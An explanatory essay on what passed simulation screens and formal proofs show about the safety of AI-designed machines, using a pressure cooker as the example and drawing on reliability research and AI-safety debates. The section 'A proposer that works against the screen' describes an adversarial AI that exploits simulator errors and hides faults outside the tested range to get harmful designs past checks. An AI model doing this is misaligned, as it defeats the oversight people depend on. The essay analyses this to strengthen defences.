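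ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page lists eight funded cybersecurity projects. A newer call invites more teams to build software with machine-checked proofs of its main security properties. The teams have to state their assumptions and work in eight-week cycles. ARIA will have a separate group attack each verified system, since an attacker can look for weaknesses in the assumptions the proof depends on.

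## What a passed simulation screen shows about safety

A machine-checked proof is no protection if one of its assumptions is false, and the same goes for a passed range screen. Suppose an AI system designs a pressure cooker with a new kind of steam vent, and the design passes in every simulated condition. To conclude that the cooker is safe to build, an engineer has to accept five premises:

1. The operating range contains the conditions the cooker will meet.
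2. The runs or enclosures cover that range.
3. The simulator is accurate enough there.
4. The specification rules out the harms that matter.
5. The cooker that leaves the factory matches the design.

For their survey, Li and colleagues collected 423 assumptions, accepting only those that an observation could contradict. A statement such as "the environment behaves reasonably" did not qualify. By that standard, premise 3 needs a numerical limit, for example that the simulated steam pressure is always within 5% of the measured pressure.

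### The range and the runs

Cooks use pressure cookers in ways that engineers don't expect. Someone will cook lentils that foam up and clog the vent, or put the cooker on a camping stove built for a much larger pot. An engineer who tries to list every cause of trouble will leave some out.

It is safer to vary effects than causes. If the simulations vary the vent's blockage from 0% to 100%, they cover lentils, limescale and causes that nobody has thought of. A pressure cooker can then pass only if it has a second way to release steam, such as a rubber plug that pops out. But this works only for effects that people know about. Filling the pot with oil to fry chicken under pressure changes the physics in a way that varying the vent's blockage does not cover.

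More computing can help most directly with premise 2. Even a tiny gap in coverage can matter if a product sells well. If a million cookers are each used 100 times a year, and one use in a million leads to a failure, there will be about 100 failures a year. More runs can lower the upper limit on that failure rate, and an enclosure can sometimes show that the rate is zero in the model.

### Why nobody can prove a simulator true

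Oreskes, Shrader-Frechette and Belitz (1994), in *Verification, Validation, and Confirmation of Numerical Models in the Earth Sciences*, argue that nobody can prove a model of a natural system true. Proof is possible only in a closed system, such as a piece of mathematics, where nothing from outside can affect the result. They illustrate an open system with the statement, "If it rains tomorrow, I will stay home and revise this paper." It rains, but the speaker is out because their mother has died. The statement described the speaker's plans honestly but incompletely. Groundwater models are incomplete in a similar way, because they need figures for the rock that nobody has fully measured.

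Agreement with measurements doesn't prove that a simulator is accurate. If someone stays home to work on a paper whenever it rains, finding them at home doesn't show that it is raining, because they may also work on the paper in good weather. Likewise, an accurate simulator would predict the pressure that an engineer measures in a cooker, but so might an inaccurate one with two errors that cancel out. Oreskes and colleagues conclude that matching measurements can only make a model more probable, and that numerous, varied measurements do this best. Engineers who call a simulator validated often mean only that it matched measurements, which Oreskes and colleagues would call confirmation.

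This argument applies to every claim about the physical world, including the claim that a particular bridge will hold, so it can't show by itself that a simulator is unfit for use. The amount of doubt varies widely, and their examples are among the harder cases. One was a proposed nuclear waste site, where the rock differs from place to place and the forecast must cover a very long time. A pressure cooker is much closer to a closed system. The factory chooses the steel, and engineers can measure every part and boil the cooker dry a hundred times to see what happens.

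One of their warnings does apply to cookers. An error too small to notice over a short period can become large over a longer one. A model of the rubber gasket that matches a month of tests may be badly wrong about the gasket after ten years in a kitchen.

### Missing harms and changed parts

A pressure cooker design that always keeps pressure within the limit passes a specification that covers only pressure, even if it lets someone open the lid while there is steam inside. A bomb that always explodes is an extreme case, because its behaviour is predictable but dangerous.

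No list of harms is complete, but lists for familiar products are good because people have had accidents with them for a long time. A new kind of machine has no accident record, but its designers can limit things that many harms require, such as stored energy, high temperatures and toxic materials. A machine that never holds more than a few joules, about enough to lift an apple a few metres, can't throw anything with much force, whatever goes wrong. It could still cause harm that takes very little energy, for example by releasing a poison.

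Premise 5 fails if a supplier switches to a cheaper gasket without telling the maker. The maker can catch many such changes by filling each cooker with water and pumping it to well above its working pressure before sale. A screen that simulates only the finished cooker also leaves out the instructions for making it. This matters more if an AI system proposes an unfamiliar chemical process, because the process could be dangerous before it produces anything to test.

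### Adding up the doubts

Let p be the highest chance of failure that the simulations allow if all five premises are true, and let q be the chance that at least one premise is false. Then

chance of failure ≤ p + q

If the premises are true, the chance of failure is at most p. If any of them is false, the simulations no longer limit that chance, so the engineer has to allow for it being as high as 100%.

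Suppose the simulations show that p is at most one in a million, and the engineer thinks there is a 1% chance that the simulator is wrong but has no other doubts. Together these add up to 1.0001%. A thousand times as many runs would reduce the total only to 1.0000001%, and no number of runs could bring it below 1%.

| Failure bound from simulation | Total with 10% doubt | Total with 1% doubt | Total with 0.1% doubt |
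|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 10.1% | 1.1% | 0.2% |
| 1 in a million | 10.0001% | 1.0001% | 0.1001% |
| Zero, from a proof | 10% | 1% | 0.1% |

An engineer with a bound of one in 1,000 and a 1% doubt about the simulator should therefore spend the next part of the budget on measurements. Running a thousand times as many simulations would cut the total from 1.1% to just over 1%, while measurements that halved the doubt would cut it to 0.6%. Doubts about the other premises also add to the total, so with a 1% doubt about each of the five, q could be as high as 5%.

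This 1% reflects uncertainty about whether the cookers have the fault, not variation between them, so the maker of a million cookers faces a 1% chance that all of them have it.

The total is also an upper limit, since a cooker may work well even if the simulator is wrong. Engineers can lower this limit with a safeguard that doesn't depend on the simulator. If tests of the rubber plug show that it would prevent nine out of ten accidents even with a badly designed vent, a 1% chance that the simulator is wrong adds only 0.1 percentage points to the total.

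It is hard to say where a figure like 1% should come from. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, give a formula for judging a method by its record. If it has succeeded n times out of n, and nothing else is known about it, the chance that it succeeds next time is

(n + 1) / (n + 2)

If a simulator was right about all 20 earlier cookers, it would have a 21/22 chance of being right about the next one, and so about a 4.5% chance of being wrong. Reducing that to 1% would take 98 correct predictions in a row. This estimate assumes that the new design resembles the old ones, which is doubtful for a new kind of vent.

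### Failure rates too low to measure

Critical equipment in airliners has to fail far less often than a pressure cooker. A common requirement is less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini note that even this rate leaves about a 10% chance of at least one such failure among 1,000 aircraft over 30 years.

Testing can't show that a system meets this requirement. If someone starts with no idea how reliable a system is and then sees it run for t₀ hours without failing, the probability that it runs for another t hours is

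t₀ / (t₀ + t)

After 1,000 hours without a failure, the system has a 50% chance of lasting another 1,000 hours, but only a 9% chance of lasting another 10,000. For the system to have a 50% chance of lasting another billion hours, the test has to run for a billion hours, or about 114,000 years.

Butler and Finelli reached the same conclusion in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. If a system had a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight, engineers testing 10,000 copies at once would wait 114 years on average for the first failure.

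Butler and Finelli also found an exception for systems that rarely have to respond, if engineers can test each response much faster than it would come up in use. If a system receives one input a month and each test takes a tenth of a second, the expected wait falls to 16 days. They caution that slow systems usually take longer to test, and that someone also has to determine whether each result is correct. Both problems may keep simulation from extending the exception to many more machines, even though a computer can simulate years of cooking in an afternoon.

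Littlewood and Strigini (2011) returned to the question in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, after computers had become much faster. They wrote that very extensive simulated testing was now feasible, but that other doubts had become more important, such as whether the test set-up and the program that judges the results were completely trustworthy. In the terms used above, p had shrunk but q had not. An engineer who uses simulation to claim a one-in-a-billion chance of failure must be about that certain the simulator is right, and it is hard to imagine what evidence could justify that confidence.

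Littlewood and Strigini argue that no single numerical limit applies to every system. Many simple hardware parts fail only when a stress gets too high, so engineers can make them stronger than necessary. Software tends to fail on particular combinations of inputs, and there is no obvious way to make it stronger. Engineers can therefore make a bolder claim about the safety of an AI-designed steel bracket than about an AI-designed machine with a complicated controller.

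How much doubt is acceptable depends on what happens if the design fails. A 1% doubt is far too much for a cooker sold to a million households, but fine for a single prototype behind a thick wall. The machines of concern in the 2022 proposal might do damage that nobody could undo or contain. People would need much more certainty before switching one on, and a simulation alone couldn't provide it.

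### A proposer that works against the screen

The value of q depends on who chose the design as well as on the simulator. Suppose a simulator would wrongly pass one in 10,000 possible cooker designs. A proposer that picks a design without regard to the simulator's errors has a 0.01% chance of picking one of these. A proposer that wants a harmful design to pass, and can work out where the simulator is wrong, may be able to pick one every time. The engineer's doubt should then be close to 100%.

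Such a proposer could also exploit the first two premises. A design that behaves harmfully only outside the operating range will pass any screen, including one based on proof. A design that behaves harmfully in only a billionth of the range will pass random sampling almost every time, since even three million runs have only a 0.3% chance of finding the fault. An accidental fault this small is usually rare in use as well, but a deliberate one may not be, because the proposer could choose conditions that are sure to arise eventually.

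As Omohundro pointed out in the 2024 discussion on LessWrong, an adversary looks for the odd cases that tests leave out. Enclosures help because they leave no gaps within the range of conditions. A device that switches the machine off when conditions leave that range also helps, provided someone other than the proposer designs it. People can also insist on simple designs, which leave less room for hidden behaviour. None of these measures helps if the simulator is wrong in a way that only the proposer knows.

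### Is checking a design easier than producing it?

People who work on AI safety disagree about whether anyone could safely use designs from an AI system much more capable than people. Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), takes the most pessimistic position in *AGI Ruin*, his 2022 list of reasons to expect disaster from advanced AI. He considers "pivotal" outputs, meaning plans or inventions powerful enough to protect the world from other dangerous AI systems. He argues that an AGI could produce one only by knowing things that people don't, so people couldn't work out everything it would do. He concludes that there is no pivotal output that people could check first and then use safely.

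His example is an air conditioner. People in the thirteenth century could have studied a correct design for one and still not understood why cold air comes out, because it uses physics they didn't know. A simulator could have predicted the cold air, but they would have had no reason to trust the prediction until they had tested the simulator's gas laws. A screen that rejects every design that relies on untested physics would have rejected the air conditioner.

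Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, replied in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022) that this claim is "probably wrong and clearly overconfident". Christiano thinks checking is much easier than producing in virtually every field of research and development. He also thinks no single act has to be pivotal, so people could rely on many smaller contributions from AI. Wei gives everyday examples of this asymmetry in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*. A finished sudoku takes moments to check, and anyone can quickly see whether a website like Instagram works, even though it takes a team of engineers years to write. However, a visitor can't tell from seeing the photos load whether the site is leaking passwords.

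John Wentworth doubts that checking is easy even for household goods. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024), he predicts that anyone who researched a random object in their home would usually find it bad in ways they had never noticed but would have paid to fix. Wentworth and Christiano have argued at length about one example, the portable air conditioner with a single hose. It blows some of the room's air outside, which draws warm air in through gaps around the doors and windows. A buyer who tests it only by feeling the cold air in front of it will miss this flaw.

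One reader of *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* objected that researching popular products mostly turns up clever features they had missed. Another pointed out that "easier than producing" doesn't mean "easy". Wentworth replied that for AI risk, a single hard-to-check property is enough to cause trouble if people's survival depends on it.

Checking that a new vent keeps the pressure below a limit is probably easier than inventing the vent. Noticing that the specification left out something it should have covered, such as the lid, may be harder than either. AI systems also now produce designs so cheaply that a thorough check can cost more than the design did.

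People can reject any design they can't analyse, as Christiano has argued about computer programs. Wentworth worries that an adversary would look for a design that only seems easy to analyse. Christiano's view seems closer to the truth for a pressure cooker, since the physics has long been understood and anyone can test the parts. Wentworth's and Yudkowsky's doubts carry more weight for molecular machines, because people have few measurements to test a simulator against.

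### Can proofs reach the physical world?

Andrew Dickson argued in a 2024 critique that mathematical proofs apply to symbols and not to physical things. Engineers used a formal tool to check the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars, but the guarantee covered only certain faults in the program, not the parachute, the weather or a broken transistor. Dickson cites an analysis that attributes about 20% of the risk in Mars missions to software, so perfect software would still leave about 80% of the risk.

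Dickson thinks the most serious AI threats are too complex to model. In 2022, one of the most advanced simulations of a living cell covered 20 minutes of a very simple cell's life, while a human body has about 36 trillion cells. He also raises a form of premise 5. Someone who receives a machine with a proof of its safety still has to check that the machine is the one the proof describes, with no hidden change to its circuits.

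Omohundro replied that people can design machines with proof in mind and choose narrower properties to prove. For example, it may be impossible to prove which DNA sequences are harmful, but a DNA synthesiser could come with a proof that it makes only sequences an authority has approved.

Omohundro also used bridges as an example. Engineers build them according to written rules, and collapses are rare. With a computer-checked proof that a bridge followed the rules, people could confirm this without trusting the designer. Another participant objected that the rules work because designers want their bridges to stand, and that someone who wanted a bridge to collapse could follow every rule and still build one that did. Omohundro agreed that current engineering practice probably couldn't withstand powerful adversaries, and said proofs would have to cover every attack those adversaries could make.

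Other participants thought Dickson had criticised an extreme version of the idea. The approach in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* allows an upper limit on the probability of harm that is above zero. Dickson answered that the approach's most interesting uses would need something very close to certainty. Another reply cited ACAS X, a system that warns pilots of possible collisions, which researchers had formally verified years earlier. Their proof covered only part of the system and assumed that aircraft would respond correctly to its instructions.

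The two sides disagree less about the facts than they seem to. Omohundro accepts that physical parts fail and that proofs depend on the physics in the model. A proof can reduce p to zero, but it doesn't change q. It would help to know how often "proved" properties turn out to be false in practice, but Littlewood and Strigini complained in 2011 that nobody was collecting this information.

Proofs are at least becoming easier to produce. In 2024, Omohundro mentioned forecasts that AI would match people with doctorates at proving theorems by 2026, and AI has since gone well beyond that level. Willison (2025) describes Martin Kleppmann's similar prediction that AI will bring formal verification into mainstream programming. Better theorem proving makes premise 2 easier to satisfy, but people still have to test the model against the world. The talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* sensibly argues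 that verification is an important part of a portfolio of safety measures as long as people don't claim too much for it.

### What a pass is good for

Screens that simulate a range of conditions are best at rejecting bad designs. Suppose an AI system proposes 1,000 pressure cooker designs, of which 100 are good, and the screen passes 90% of the good designs and 5% of the bad ones.

| | Good designs | Bad designs | Share of correct results |
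|---|---|---|---|
| Passed | 90 | 45 | 67% |
| Rejected | 10 | 855 | 99% |

Of the 135 cooker designs that passed the screen, 45 are bad, so a pass alone is a poor reason to start selling a cooker. But the screen reduced the number of designs engineers need to examine from 1,000 to 135, and it rejected only ten of the 100 good ones. If the AI system were worse at designing cookers and only 10 of the 1,000 designs were good, about 85% of the designs that passed the same screen would be bad.

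Simulation is also useful for ranking the designs that pass the screen. If the simulator underestimates every pressure by 10%, the cooker with the lowest simulated pressure still has the lowest real pressure. Ranking works best for similar designs, because the simulator tends to make similar errors on them. It is less reliable if one cooker has a spring-loaded vent and another has a kind of vent that nobody has built before.

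Finally, the results can help engineers decide what to test, which is the kind of guidance Oreskes and colleagues think models are mainly useful for. Suppose the simulated pressure came closest to the limit with a full pot, a strong stove and a vent that was 70% blocked. The engineers should test that combination first, from behind the thick wall. If gasket stiffness changed the peak pressure by 30% and altitude changed it by only 2%, they should measure a few dozen gaskets before testing a cooker at high altitude.
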